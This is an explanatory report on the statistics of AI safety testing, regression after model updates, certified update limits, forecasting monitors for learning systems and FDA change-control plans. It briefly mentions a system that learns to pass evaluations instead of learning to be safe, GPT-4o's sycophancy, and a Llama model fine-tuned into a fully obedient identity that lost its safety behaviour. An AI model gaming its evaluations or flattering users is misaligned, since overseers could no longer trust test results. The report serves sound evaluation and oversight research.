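
The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the warning behind it, that seeing no harmful events doesn't show the risk is zero.

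If a system passes 300 trials without a failure, its developer can say only that the failure rate is probably below 1%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calculates that, for software that reads financial documents, supporting a bound of 0.1% requires 2,995 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, supporting the 1% bound takes 473 trials instead of 299.

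Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on how often people use the system. An assistant that fails on 1% of a million daily requests fails 10,000 times a day.

A related question is how much a clean result should change anyone's opinion. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined it for tests that try to provoke harmful answers. (Kaur works at a security company, but the arithmetic is easy to check.) Take one model that fails with probability p and a better one that fails half as often. The better one is more likely to get through n trials without a failure, by a factor of

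((1 − p/2) / (1 − p))^n.

Kaur used 520 prompts, the number in the public AdvBench set. If the worse model fails 1% of the time, the factor is about 14, which is strong evidence for the better one. If it fails 0.1% of the time, the factor is only 1.3. A test of ordinary size can therefore reveal a lot about common failures but little about rare ones.

Making a test better at distinguishing safe models from unsafe ones helps more than adding cases. Kaur illustrates this with invented numbers for a skilled attack that breaks an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. A single failed attack then favours the safe model by a factor of nine. Matching that evidence would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts if the unsafe model fails on 0.1% of them and the safe one on 0.05%.

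### Why catalogue cases are not a random sample

The rule of three assumes that each trial is a random draw from the situations the developer cares about. Catalogue cases don't meet this assumption because they are past failures, which are more unusual than the situations in ordinary use. The developer has also already repaired the system on these same cases, so passing them is little evidence that it can handle unusual situations nobody has listed.

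The cases may not be independent either. Suppose 300 cases consist of 30 groups of ten near-copies, and all the cases in a group pass or fail together. The developer has in effect run 30 trials, so the upper bound would be 9.5% instead of 1%, even if the groups were a random sample.

Published safety results can be hard to interpret for similar reasons. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared reports of zero or nearly zero failures from several developers. OpenAI's figure came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic counted tasks, giving the model 30 attempts at each, and Google gave Gemini between 5 and 30 attempts, depending on the task's complexity. These counts can't go straight into the formula as independent trials. If a report gives 0% without the number of trials or the rounding method, readers can't tell whether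 the model never failed.

To get a proper sample, a developer can draw requests at random from recent use, as OpenAI does when it replays old conversations. For driving, engineers could define a range of scenes and have a program draw from it at random. To recreate the case of the towed pickup that two Waymo cars hit, the program might vary the towing angle, speed, distance and light. If the car passes all 300 randomly drawn scenes, its simulated failure rate across that range is probably below 1%.

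The developer therefore needs a random set of cases alongside the catalogue to estimate how often the system fails overall.

### Several runs for each case

When outputs are random, each case has its own failure rate, and the rule of three applies to repeated runs of that case. To show that the system fails a case less than 5% of the time, the developer needs 59 runs without a failure. Testing 200 cases this way takes 11,800 runs after each update. Showing that every case fails less than 1% of the time would take 59,800 runs.

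Common practice falls well short of this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends running a task 10 to 50 times and requiring a minimum pass rate, such as 80% for a task that should succeed 90% of the time, or 100% for a safety-critical task. But a task that passes all 10 runs could still fail up to 26% of the time, and one that passes all 50 could fail up to 5.8% of the time.

Requiring every run to pass can also block a system whose failure rate is acceptable. Suppose a system fails each of 200 critical cases 0.1% of the time, and its owner accepts that rate. If each case is run 50 times, the system will fail ten of the 10,000 runs on average and will almost never pass them all. A developer who blocks every such version will soon be tempted to rerun the test until it passes. It is better to decide beforehand how many failures to tolerate, and to investigate any serious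 failure whatever the total.

More runs of one prompt also can't replace more versions of it, because a model might refuse one wording in all 300 runs and comply with another every time. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measures separately how much a model's choices vary when a prompt is repeated and how much they vary when irrelevant details change.

*AgentAssay* (2026) estimates that software agents need about 100 runs per scenario, or 5,000 for each check of a 50-scenario suite. It proposes to reduce the testing needed by a factor of 5 to 20, partly by adjusting the number of runs to how much the agent's behaviour varies, and partly by analysing records of earlier runs. At best, each check would still take the equivalent of 250 runs. The records help only with testing the version that produced them, so each update still needs some fresh runs.

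### Twenty decisions in a row

A test that is reliable enough for one update may not be reliable enough for many. Suppose each harmful update has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a developer tests 20 harmful updates, the chance of approving at least one is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

At Cursor's fastest pace of more than 400 versions in three months, the chance of approving at least one harmful version would be 87%, even if only one version in ten were harmful. The developer would not know which approval was the mistake. This problem is separate from overfitting to a reused list, and it would remain if every update were tested on completely new cases.

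One remedy is to make each test stricter. If each of the 20 harmful updates has a 0.25% chance of being wrongly approved, the chance of approving at least one stays below 5%. But the developer must then run more trials or reject more good updates. A developer who doesn't know how many updates are coming has to keep making the tests stricter, until hardly any update can pass.

A second problem is that small losses can add up over many updates. Developers usually accept an update that is slightly worse on some measure, because proving that nothing got worse takes a very large test. Suppose the old and new versions give different results on 5% of cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of half a percentage point, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the developer needs about 12,000 cases. Most developers would settle for a rule that allows a loss of that size. Under that rule, 20 updates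 that each lose half a point would all be accepted, and the final version would be ten points worse than the original.

### Bio-creep and how to limit it

Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. A trial may show that a new drug is not much worse than the standard one. If doctors adopt the new drug and the next trial uses it as the comparison, a series of successful trials can lead to a drug that is clearly worse than the original.

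Feng, Emerson and Simon studied the same risk in diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). At the time, US regulators were considering whether to let companies make planned updates without a new review. Feng and colleagues judged each model by its sensitivity (the share of sick people it identifies) and its specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears). They considered an update acceptable if it was at most five points worse on either measure and better on at least one.

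Their main remedy is to compare each proposal with every version approved so far, starting with the oldest and stopping as soon as the proposal fails a comparison. Because each proposal must pass every comparison, a system that declines slowly will eventually fail against one of the early versions.

The policy also has an error budget. Let α_t be the chance of a wrong approval that the policy allows for the proposal at time t. Within a chosen period, these allowances must satisfy

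α_1 + α_2 + … ≤ α.

The researchers set α to 0.2 over a window of 15 time points, which limits the expected number of bad approvals in any such window to 0.2. If 20 tests shared this budget equally, each could use 0.01. When a test leaves the window, its share becomes available again, which keeps the tests from growing ever stricter. A second version of the policy also restores some of the budget whenever an update proves clearly better than the previous best.

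They compared this with simpler policies in 50 simulations of each situation. In the first, each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one proposal to the next. In the second, proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. In the third, the developer retrained one model on a growing set of data, which usually improved it.

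| Approval policy | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Ups and downs: final sensitivity | Growing data: average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | No better than chance | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Compare with all approved versions, with an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

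Comparing with the latest version allowed bio-creep in the first situation, with a loss of seven points. Comparing with the first version prevented this but did badly in the second situation, because it allowed the software to lose any gains made since the beginning. Only comparing with all approved versions did well in both.

Feng and colleagues conclude that the remedy doesn't greatly reduce the chance of approving good updates, but the results in the last column are less favorable. All the policies that allowed updates ended at about 95%, but the careful one took longer to get there, and its average was almost ten points lower than approving everything. For a patient tested during the delay, that difference could mean a missed diagnosis. Most of the gap came from testing at all, since the two simpler comparisons were only about two points better than the careful policy.

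The guarantee also needs newly collected data for each decision, and maintaining it indefinitely would block many good updates. One proposal is to use an automatic policy for everyday changes and have experts do a full review every couple of years.

The simplest protection for an edge-case catalogue is a fixed standard. If a car must stay stopped for a school bus in at least 999 of 1,000 simulated scenes, a version that does so in only 998 fails, whatever the previous version scored. A relative rule such as "no worse than last time" is riskier, and anyone who uses one needs to keep the older versions, or at least their results on the same cases.

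### When the data keep changing

Comparing an update with old versions works only if the versions' ranking stays fairly stable. In another simulation, Feng and colleagues kept changing which of two models was better. The policy approved updates that looked good at the time, and its average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never updating.

Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, proposed a method that learns how readily to approve updates. It runs several approval strategies side by side, from trusting every update to trusting none, and gives each one a weight. After each period, it multiplies a strategy's weight by

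e^(−λL)

where L is the average loss the strategy produced on new cases and λ sets how fast the weights adjust. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Strategies that have been doing badly soon lose their influence.

The software can also abstain and leave a case to a doctor, which counts as a fixed loss δ. If the data don't change too much between periods, the developer can choose the settings so that the expected average loss stays below δ plus a chosen margin. In four simulated situations, no fixed strategy was always best, but the version that chose among 12 strategies matched or beat the best fixed one each time.

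The results on real data were less striking. One test used records of more than 40,000 intensive-care patients to predict deaths in hospital, and the other predicted star ratings from Yelp reviews. Approving every update worked best on the hospital data, and a simple repeated statistical test worked best on the reviews. Feng's method did nearly as well both times, and it doesn't require a developer to know in advance which strategy will suit the data.

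The method needs correct answers for a fresh random sample in every period, which a hospital may have but an assistant's developer often doesn't. It also controls only the average loss, so an update that fails badly in one rare situation could still pass.

### Which tests can a developer skip?

A developer who can't afford the full catalogue after every update might test more after a large change than after a small one. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found a promising way to measure the size. For each input x in the new training task, they compared the old model's probabilities for each output y with the new model's:

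Σ p_old(y | x) log( p_old(y | x) / p_new(y | x) )

where the sum runs over all outputs. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two models behave identically on x. Its average over the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in language models. The size of the change in the weights was not a consistent guide. The method is cheap because it requires no old test cases.

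Other results are weaker. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), the correlation between this measure and forgetting was only 0.52, and a larger change did not always mean more forgetting. Because the divergence is an average, it may also barely move if an update changes behaviour in only one rare situation, which is the kind a catalogue is meant to cover. The amount of training data is an even worse guide. When Zheng and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment that used ten examples to give a Llama 2 model a new, completely obedient identity, the model's safety score fell from 100% to 0%.

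A jump in a model's error on new training material may help testers decide when to stop an update and test. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), this error jumped after the first update, and the model's accuracy on a reasoning task then fell from 61.7% to 45.1% after two updates and to 3.1% after twenty. With two other kinds of further training, the jump was smaller or absent, but the old ability still eroded. A jump is therefore a good reason to run the full catalogue, but the catalogue may still be needed without one.

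Testing by risk means giving the most dangerous cases the most runs. Suppose a developer can do 10,000 runs across 200 cases. With 50 runs each, a case that never fails gets an upper bound of 5.8% on its failure rate. If the developer instead gives 300 runs to each of the 20 most dangerous cases and 22 to each of the others, the bound falls to 1% for the dangerous cases and rises to 13% for the rest. This is usually sensible, but the developer has to know which cases are dangerous, and a danger with no test, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy, gets no runs.

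The third approach is to test only the parts that an update could have affected. This works best when a system has separate parts, such as skills that share no code. It is much less reliable in a neural network, where any training can affect any answer. *CapTrack* (2026) measured how models changed after further training on legal material. Some Llama models lost up to 29.4% of their robustness across languages, and the Llama models' use of formatting such as bullet points and tables fell by 41.3%. A developer who reran only legal cases would have missed both declines. Clear divisions between components can also mislead developers about what to retest, as Waymo's school-bus failure showed.

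Researchers have tried to predict which individual answers an update will break, so that developers could retest just those. *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (2026) reports that five such predictions failed on new data. Relying on tests that are quick to grade is also risky. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), most of the losses after fine-tuning appeared when models had to write code, solve mathematics problems or respond to unsafe requests. Scores on multiple-choice and similar tests stayed fairly stable, so a developer who relied on those would have missed most of the losses.

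Whichever rule a developer uses to skip cases, they can check it with little extra testing by running a random tenth of the skipped cases after each update. This sample has an 88% chance of including at least one broken case if the update broke 20 of the skipped cases, but only a 10% chance if it broke one. Developers should therefore always run any case whose failure could kill someone.

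## Can learning be constrained or forecast so that old results stay valid?

Retesting can catch a broken case only after the update that broke it. Developers could avoid much of this retesting by training each new version to preserve old answers, or by predicting when learning will damage them. Researchers have tested several ways to constrain updates, mostly on small models. Forecasting how a system will behave as it keeps learning is still largely a proposal.

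### Penalising departures from the old model

Ordinary training takes no account of which cases the old version got right. Yan and colleagues, who proposed the negative flip rate, also proposed positive-congruent training, which adds a penalty for departing from the old model. The developer trains the new model to minimise

E + λ Σ (α + β c_i) D_i

where E is the usual training error and the sum runs over the training examples. D_i measures how far the new model's scores for example i are from the old model's, for instance as half the squared distance between them. The value of c_i is 1 if the old model got the example right and 0 if it didn't. The constants λ, α and β set the strength of the penalty.

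The researchers used α = 1 and β = 5. These values penalize a departure from the old model six times as heavily where the old model was right as where it was wrong, so the new model is freer to correct old mistakes.

In a second training run of the ResNet-18 image classifier, starting from different random weights, the penalty cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%. The new network misclassified 3.4% of the images the old one had classified correctly, instead of 9.2%, and its error rate was only 0.2 percentage points higher than without the penalty.

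The balance between the constants matters. Penalising all departures equally gave a negative flip rate of 3.90%. Penalising only departures from right answers gave 5.25%. The researchers think this is because the new model needs all the examples to learn how the old one behaves. Raising β to 20 gave 6.94%, which was worse than using no penalty.

The penalty also reduces the accuracy gained from an update, by about a tenth when the larger ResNet-50 replaced ResNet-18. It helped least when the new network had to learn 500 extra classes, where negative flips fell only from 8.05% to 7.07%. Extra classes crowd the old ones and shrink the margins between them. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* describes a way to protect the old classes' margins, but the new classes then get smaller margins, and the model may learn those classes poorly.

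### Averaging models and mixing weights

Some negative flips come from the randomness of training, which a developer can average out. If training runs vary independently, averaging the scores from m of them divides the variance by m. In *ELODI*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2022) trained eight copies of a network from different random starts and averaged their scores. They then trained a single network to reproduce the average, so the released model runs as fast as an ordinary one.

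This halved the negative flips between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 and also improved accuracy. However, it requires training eight extra networks for each version, and it works best if the developer built the old version in the same way. Averaging can't remove flips caused by a lasting difference between two designs, however many copies the developer trains.

Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, tested a cheaper method on text classifiers. They trained the old model further on the old and new data together, then mixed the two sets of weights:

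θ_mix = γ θ_old + (1 − γ) θ_new

Setting γ to 1 gives the old model, and setting it to 0 gives the new one. A developer can try several values after training, whereas changing the strength of a training penalty requires retraining. The method depends on starting the new model from the old weights. When the researchers started from the original pretrained model instead, the new model ended up three times as far from the old one, and most mixtures of the two were inaccurate.

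The table compares each method with ordinary retraining. For positive-congruent training, it shows the version of the penalty that left the fewest flips.

| Method | Update | Negative flips, ordinary → treated | New model's accuracy, ordinary → treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-congruent training | ResNet-18, trained again | 6.44% → 2.35% | 69.7% → 69.5% |
| Positive-congruent training | ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | 4.89% → 2.90% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
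| Positive-congruent training | 500 classes to 1,000 | 8.05% → 7.07% | 76.4% → 75.9% |
| ELODI | ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | 4.30% → 2.11% | 75.3% → 76.9% |
| Weight interpolation | Requests to an assistant, more data | 3.3% → 1.4% | 83.4% → 83.4% |
| Weight interpolation | Requests to a bank, more data | 3.0% → 0.8% | 86.2% → 85.5% |
| Weight interpolation | News articles, one new topic | 3.5% → 3.6% | 87.9% → 87.6% |

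Mixing the old and new models' weights didn't help with the news articles because the old model had never been trained on the new topic. Moving the weights towards the old model's made performance on that topic worse, and no mixture that kept the target accuracy had fewer flips than ordinary retraining.

All these methods lower the rate of broken cases, but none guarantees that any particular case will still pass. The 1.4% for the assistant is 1.7% of the old model's successes. At that rate, an update would break about three cases in a catalogue of 200, so the developer would still have to rerun the catalogue.

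A developer can also keep the old model running and send it the requests that the new one is likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu demonstrated this in principle, using differences between the two models' outputs to identify risky requests. Those differences were most often useful for harder mathematics and programming, while the new model's own confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. Combining signals rarely worked better than using the best one alone. The developer has to pay for both models, and requests sent to the old one don't benefit from the new one's improvements.

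### Certifying a region of weights

A penalty makes damage less likely, but a hard limit on the weights can rule some damage out. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for a region T around the current weights in which every possible model meets a stated requirement:

average of φ(θ, x) ≤ δ for every θ in T

φ measures how badly a model with weights θ does on a case x, and δ is the highest average φ the developer will accept. In the experiments, the requirement was a minimum accuracy on an earlier task. As long as later updates stay inside T, the requirement holds whatever the new training data contain.

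A region contains infinitely many sets of weights, so nobody can test them all. The researchers instead make T a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight, and calculate the worst output that any weights in the box could produce.

Suppose the right answer to some input scores 2w₁ and a wrong answer scores 2w₂. If w₁ must stay between 0.9 and 1.1, and w₂ between 0.5 and 0.8, the right answer scores at least 1.8 and the wrong one at most 1.6, so the right answer wins for all weights in these ranges. If w₂ could rise to 1.0, the wrong answer could score 2.0, and the right answer would no longer be guaranteed to win. For a whole network, a program carries such ranges through the model layer by layer, which takes at most four times the computation of a normal run.

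A very small box is easy to certify but leaves almost no room to learn, so the program widens the limits as far as the requirement allows. During later training, it moves any weight that crosses a limit back to that limit. If the system learns several tasks in turn, each task adds its own box. The weights must stay where all the boxes overlap, and this overlap usually shrinks with each task.

The researchers tested the method on a small network that read handwritten digits, and on a photograph classifier in which only the last part could learn. They also tested text classifiers for hate speech and for positive or negative opinions. In the text classifiers, existing language models turned each text into a list of numbers, and the researchers trained only a single layer on top. The method guaranteed a useful minimum accuracy on the first set of texts, sometimes with slightly lower accuracy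 on the new ones.

The digit experiments show how much learning the limits can prevent. When the network had to learn new digits in addition to those it already knew, the basic method reached only 20% accuracy on the second task. Accuracy rose to 73% when the researchers froze 82.5% of the weights and left free those that mattered most for the new digits. But they needed examples of the new digits to choose those weights, and without such examples the best result was 39%. The certified method also took 43 seconds on a pair of digit tasks, compared with 16 for ordinary training.

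Large networks are harder to certify. The calculated ranges become looser as a network gets deeper and wider, so the weights in the early layers may be allowed to change very little. A valid certificate for a whole language model might therefore leave it unable to learn much.

### Why a certificate does not cover every edge case

The requirement concerns average accuracy over all the cases the system will meet, but the calculation uses a sample of N cases. To allow for an unlucky sample, the developer has to subtract

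√(ln(1/r) / (2N))

from the certified accuracy, where r is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. With 1,000 cases and r = 0.05, this is 3.9 percentage points. A guarantee of 95% accuracy on the sample therefore supports a guarantee of about 91% overall.

A 91% accuracy requirement allows 9% of cases to fail, and an update can change which cases those are. An update could repair a hundred harmless errors, break one dangerous case and still meet the requirement. A situation that arises once in 100,000 cases has only a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of 1,000. The developer can't fix this by filling the sample with catalogue cases, because the formula holds only for a random sample.

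A developer can instead require the right behaviour in every listed case. In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) did this for agents that learn by trial and error in small grid worlds, such as a frozen lake with holes in the ice. They marked an action as unsafe if it had any chance of leading straight into danger, and listed every position where an unsafe action was possible. They then calculated a box of weights that kept the agent's preferred action safe in every listed position, and trained the agent on a new task while keeping its weights inside that box.

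For comparison, they used elastic weight consolidation, a common method that penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for an old task. Agents trained this way could forget their safe behaviour, because a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. No reward, however large, can override the limits set by the box.

This keeps resolved cases in the catalogue from failing again, provided the agent always takes its preferred action. It works in a grid world because someone can list every dangerous position. Nobody can do that for a road, so a certified driving system could still have unlisted failures. The guarantee covers only the old task, so the agent may behave dangerously in the new one.

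### Running copies through simulated histories

Confining weights to a box doesn't help with an assistant that learns by writing notes, because its weights never change. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a method that would work for any kind of learning. Before release, evaluators would run many copies of the system through long simulated histories and observe how each copy's behaviour changes.

Some histories would follow a script, which could include an attack. Others would use simulated users who react to what the system does, or let the system choose what to do next. The copies would learn from feedback as the released system does. At regular intervals, the evaluators would pause learning, test each copy and then let it continue. Without the pause, the system would also learn from the tests. Barez warns that a system evaluated while it learns may learn to pass evaluations instead of learning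 to be safe.

For example, evaluators could have some copies of a coding assistant spend six simulated months working with security researchers, and others spend six simulated months building websites. They could then compare how often each group helps a stranger write malware.

The results would also provide training data for a predictive monitor. Each example would contain a copy's state, the interactions that followed and its later test results. After release, the monitor would use a deployed copy's state to estimate, for example, the chance that the copy will refuse too few harmful requests 20 sessions later. It would also report the uncertainty of its estimates and warn if a copy became hard to predict or seemed to be under attack.

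Long forecasts are harder because the system's behaviour affects what it learns later. If an assistant becomes more flattering, its users may respond differently, and it will then learn from those responses. The monitor therefore has to predict how users will respond as well as how the assistant will change.

Pacchiardi and colleagues set out a research programme but report no experiments. They point to one existing forecaster, a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up within a single conversation. Others have tried parts of the simulation method with much shorter histories, as in SEABench. The customer-service agent was stable for many rounds before it failed around round 60, which is a reason for caution about forecasting.

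### Two obstacles to forecasting

A predictive monitor depends on similar copies with similar experiences behaving similarly. Some systems don't work this way. In a chaotic system, a small initial difference d_0 grows roughly as

d_t = d_0 e^(kt)

where k is the rate of growth. This is why nobody can forecast the weather far ahead, although meteorologists understand the equations that govern it.

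Suppose the error in the monitor's estimate of a deployed copy's state doubles every session, and the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown a thousandfold. The forecast is then good for about ten sessions. Making the initial estimate a thousand times more accurate would add only about ten more. Pacchiardi and colleagues think learning AI systems could plausibly behave like this, because small changes pass through many complicated steps, but they don't show that any current system does.

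The other obstacle is that a learning system may settle into one of several stable patterns of behaviour. Once an assistant has stored a few notes that favour one approach, those notes affect what it retrieves and writes next, and approving users can strengthen the pattern. Every simulated history might end in a harmless pattern, while an unusual sequence of requests could lead a deployed copy into a harmful one. The harmful behaviour may then continue long after those requests end.

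Either obstacle can exist without the other, and both make good results much weaker evidence than bad ones. If two almost identical copies diverge sharply, the system can be sensitive to small differences. If one history ends in harmful behaviour, such behaviour is possible. But to rule out harmful behaviour, evaluators would need to know something about every possible state and history, including those they never simulated.

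Simulations that end without harm can still put an upper bound on how common harmful outcomes are. By the rule of three, 300 simulated histories without a harmful outcome suggest that fewer than about 1% of histories lead to one, if the simulations are a random sample of real use. If a million copies learn separately, up to about 10,000 could still end badly. The bound doesn't apply to attackers, because they can search for a harmful history rather than wait for one to occur by chance.

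### Making a learning system easier to predict

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that developers choose learning methods that avoid these obstacles. One option is a contractive update rule. If two copies in states z_1 and z_2 have the same experience, such a rule brings them closer together:

|z_1′ − z_2′| ≤ c |z_1 − z_2|

where z_1′ and z_2′ are the states after the update and c is less than 1. Differences then fade instead of growing, so long forecasts become possible. But the effects of old lessons fade too. With c = 0.9, less than a tenth of a lesson's original effect on the state remains after 22 more updates. A useful lesson would soon disappear unless the system kept meeting it.

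Designers could also stop a system from accumulating more experience than the monitor can reliably forecast, or pause and reverse learning when the monitor's forecasts become unreliable. Both measures would keep the system closer to behaviour that evaluators have seen, but it would adapt less to its users.

How predictably a system learns also depends on what it seeks out. Rewarding curiosity would lead it into states that evaluators might otherwise never see, but would also make its path more sensitive to small differences. If it were rewarded for avoiding surprises, it would be steadier but might get stuck in one pattern. Nobody has yet shown that any of these designs lets a general-purpose assistant learn usefully while its behavior can still be forecast reliably.

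### Are simulated histories worth the trouble?

Pacchiardi and colleagues expect existing filters, which check a system's inputs and outputs, to remain useful for blocking plainly harmful outputs. But filters may not be enough, because a system could develop abilities or tendencies that they were never designed to catch, or that they catch only once they have become a problem.

Another suggestion is to test the system after every learning step, as researchers often do with narrower systems, but that is impractical for a general-purpose assistant.

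Critics could also argue that the method differs little from current practice, since developers already fine-tune models and attack them before release to find out what they might do. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that the aim is similar, but their method would add information about the experiences a released copy is likely to have, and later about those it has had. Nobody has compared the two approaches, so it is unclear whether this information improves predictions enough to justify the extra work.

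Complete testing of software agents before release is already impossible, because users can combine a language model with tools and instructions that its developer never saw. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that many of these agents also learn during use, so evaluators need to study the agents' histories as well.

The most serious doubt is whether a general-purpose learning system can avoid both obstacles. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that this may be impossible and say that only experiments can settle it. If it is impossible, monitors would be unreliable over long periods, but simulated histories would still be worth running because a single bad one can reveal a danger before release.

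### Limits on drift

Barez, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes measuring how far a deployed system has changed from the version evaluators tested. If the change exceeds a set limit, the developer would have to evaluate the system again. Because the tested version stays fixed as the baseline, this also guards against bio-creep.

A drift limit needs a measure of distance that reflects danger. A certified box of weights is a strict drift limit, inside which the stated requirement is proven to hold. The average change in outputs is easier to measure for a large model, but it can hide a rare and serious change. If an update changes behaviour on only one input in 10,000, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence on that input is 5, the average divergence rises by only 0.0005.

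Such measures have also had mixed success at predicting forgetting, so a small drift is a poor reason to skip the most important cases.

Barez also suggests keeping a detailed log of what a system learns. After a failure, the log could help investigators find out which experience caused it and which other copies of the system had the same experience, though it can't prevent the failure.

### Separate stable parts

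Barez also proposes keeping safety behaviour in a part of the system that doesn't learn. Earlier experiments show that freezing part of the system is not enough. The Llama model trained with LoRA kept its original weights, and the coding agent that stored strategies kept all its weights, yet both became much less safe.

In both cases, the part that learned could change what the whole system did. A stable part protects people better if it can override the part that learns. Waymo's school-bus repair does this by giving priority to the rule to stay stopped.

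A fixed filter on a chatbot's answers could play a similar role. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend filters for features that learning doesn't affect, such as toxic language. A filter is less suitable when the right answer depends on context. For example, an assistant may be allowed to share a medical record with the patient but not with the patient's employer.

### Checks on internal mechanisms

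Testers can't try every harmful request, so Barez suggests checking whether the internal mechanisms that produce a model's refusals are still there and still connected to its answers. If researchers knew that 50 internal features were responsible for refusals, a program could check those 50 after every update and might find damage before the model's behaviour changed.

Barez wrote in January 2026 that the tools for this did not yet exist, because current methods describe a model at one moment and can't reliably track its mechanisms as it learns. None of the essay's other proposals was fully developed either. Researchers have since tested certified regions in grid worlds and compared measures of drift on real model releases, but those results don't provide a working system for monitoring an assistant as it learns.

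The experiments on damaged refusals suggest that an internal check would need to compare the refusal signal with the signal for complying. The damaged Llama model still had a refusal signal, so a check for that signal alone could have passed it. Comparing the two might have caught the problem, because the signal for complying was stronger.

Internal checks also have a coverage problem, because someone has to know which behaviour matters and find the mechanism behind it before a program can monitor it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o, and a developer who hasn't thought to test for a behaviour is unlikely to have mapped its mechanism.

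## What do regulators require when an approved system keeps learning?

A regulator approves a medical device after reviewing evidence about one version of it. If the software then keeps learning, hospitals may soon be using a version that nobody has reviewed. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that US regulators evaluate a device at one point in time and expect it to stay largely the same. A maker generally has to apply again to change the device significantly.

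China's regulator is stricter and doesn't allow devices to learn while doctors are using them, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. Makers can retrain a device and release a new version, but they need a new review if the added training data make a statistically significant difference to its performance. Whether they need a review therefore depends heavily on the size of the test, because even a large change may not be statistically significant on a few dozen cases.

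The US and the EU both let makers get certain changes approved in advance.

### The US change control plan

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, proposed the predetermined change control plan in 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022. The maker submits the plan with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can later make the planned changes without applying again. Plans are optional, as FDA staff stressed in a webinar on the agency's *Final Guidance* (2025).

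In FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the agency recommends three parts:

| Part | What the maker writes down |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, how often it will happen, whether software will make it automatically, and whether it will reach every device or only some |
| Modification protocol | The data, retraining methods, tests and pass marks for each change, and how the update will reach users |
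| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together |

The FDA issued the current version of this guidance in August 2025, with the same three parts. The recommendations aren't binding, but makers have to follow a plan once the FDA has authorised it. A maker who departs from its authorised plan would generally be selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device, which the FDA can ask a court to seize.

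The FDA recommends that makers compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version, which guards against bio-creep. It also recommends testing the whole device, since a change to one component can cause a failure in another, as in Waymo's school-bus recall. It asks how makers will stop developers from learning too much about reused test data, and which "challenging cases" they will test. A maker could answer the last question with an edge-case catalogue.

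The plan should also state that if a change fails its tests, the maker will record the failure and won't release the change. The maker may repeat a test if an investigation shows that the cause of the failure had nothing to do with the plan. This makes sense if, for example, some test images were corrupted. But if the maker wrongly blames an unrelated cause, a bad update gets a second chance to pass by luck.

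One maker has used such a plan to update Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The maker also checked that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients.

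### An illustration: software that checks feeding tubes

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that examines chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The maker wants to retrain it to catch more misplaced tubes and work with more X-ray machines. The plan below for this software is invented, including all its numbers.

Suppose the original version catches 90% of misplaced tubes. The maker sets aside 400 X-rays with misplaced tubes and 400 with correctly placed ones. In 40 of the images with misplaced tubes, the patient is lying at an angle, which makes the tube harder to follow. The maker also keeps a catalogue of 60 images that earlier versions got wrong and the current version gets right.

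| Planned change | Test | What would stop the change |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on new X-rays from similar patients | All 800 images | The new version catches fewer misplaced tubes than the original or the latest version, or wrongly flags more than 10% of the correct ones |
| Retrain on new X-rays from similar patients | The 40 images of patients lying at an angle | It catches fewer than 34 of the 40 misplaced tubes |
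| Add a new X-ray machine | A new set of images from that machine | Its accuracy is not equivalent to its accuracy on the old machines |
| Either change | The catalogue of 60 images | Any of the 60 fails again |

The maker retrains the software, and it now catches 376 of 400 misplaced tubes (94%), up from 360 (90%). But among the patients lying at an angle, it catches 30 of 40, down from 36. The maker can't release this version, even though it is better on average.

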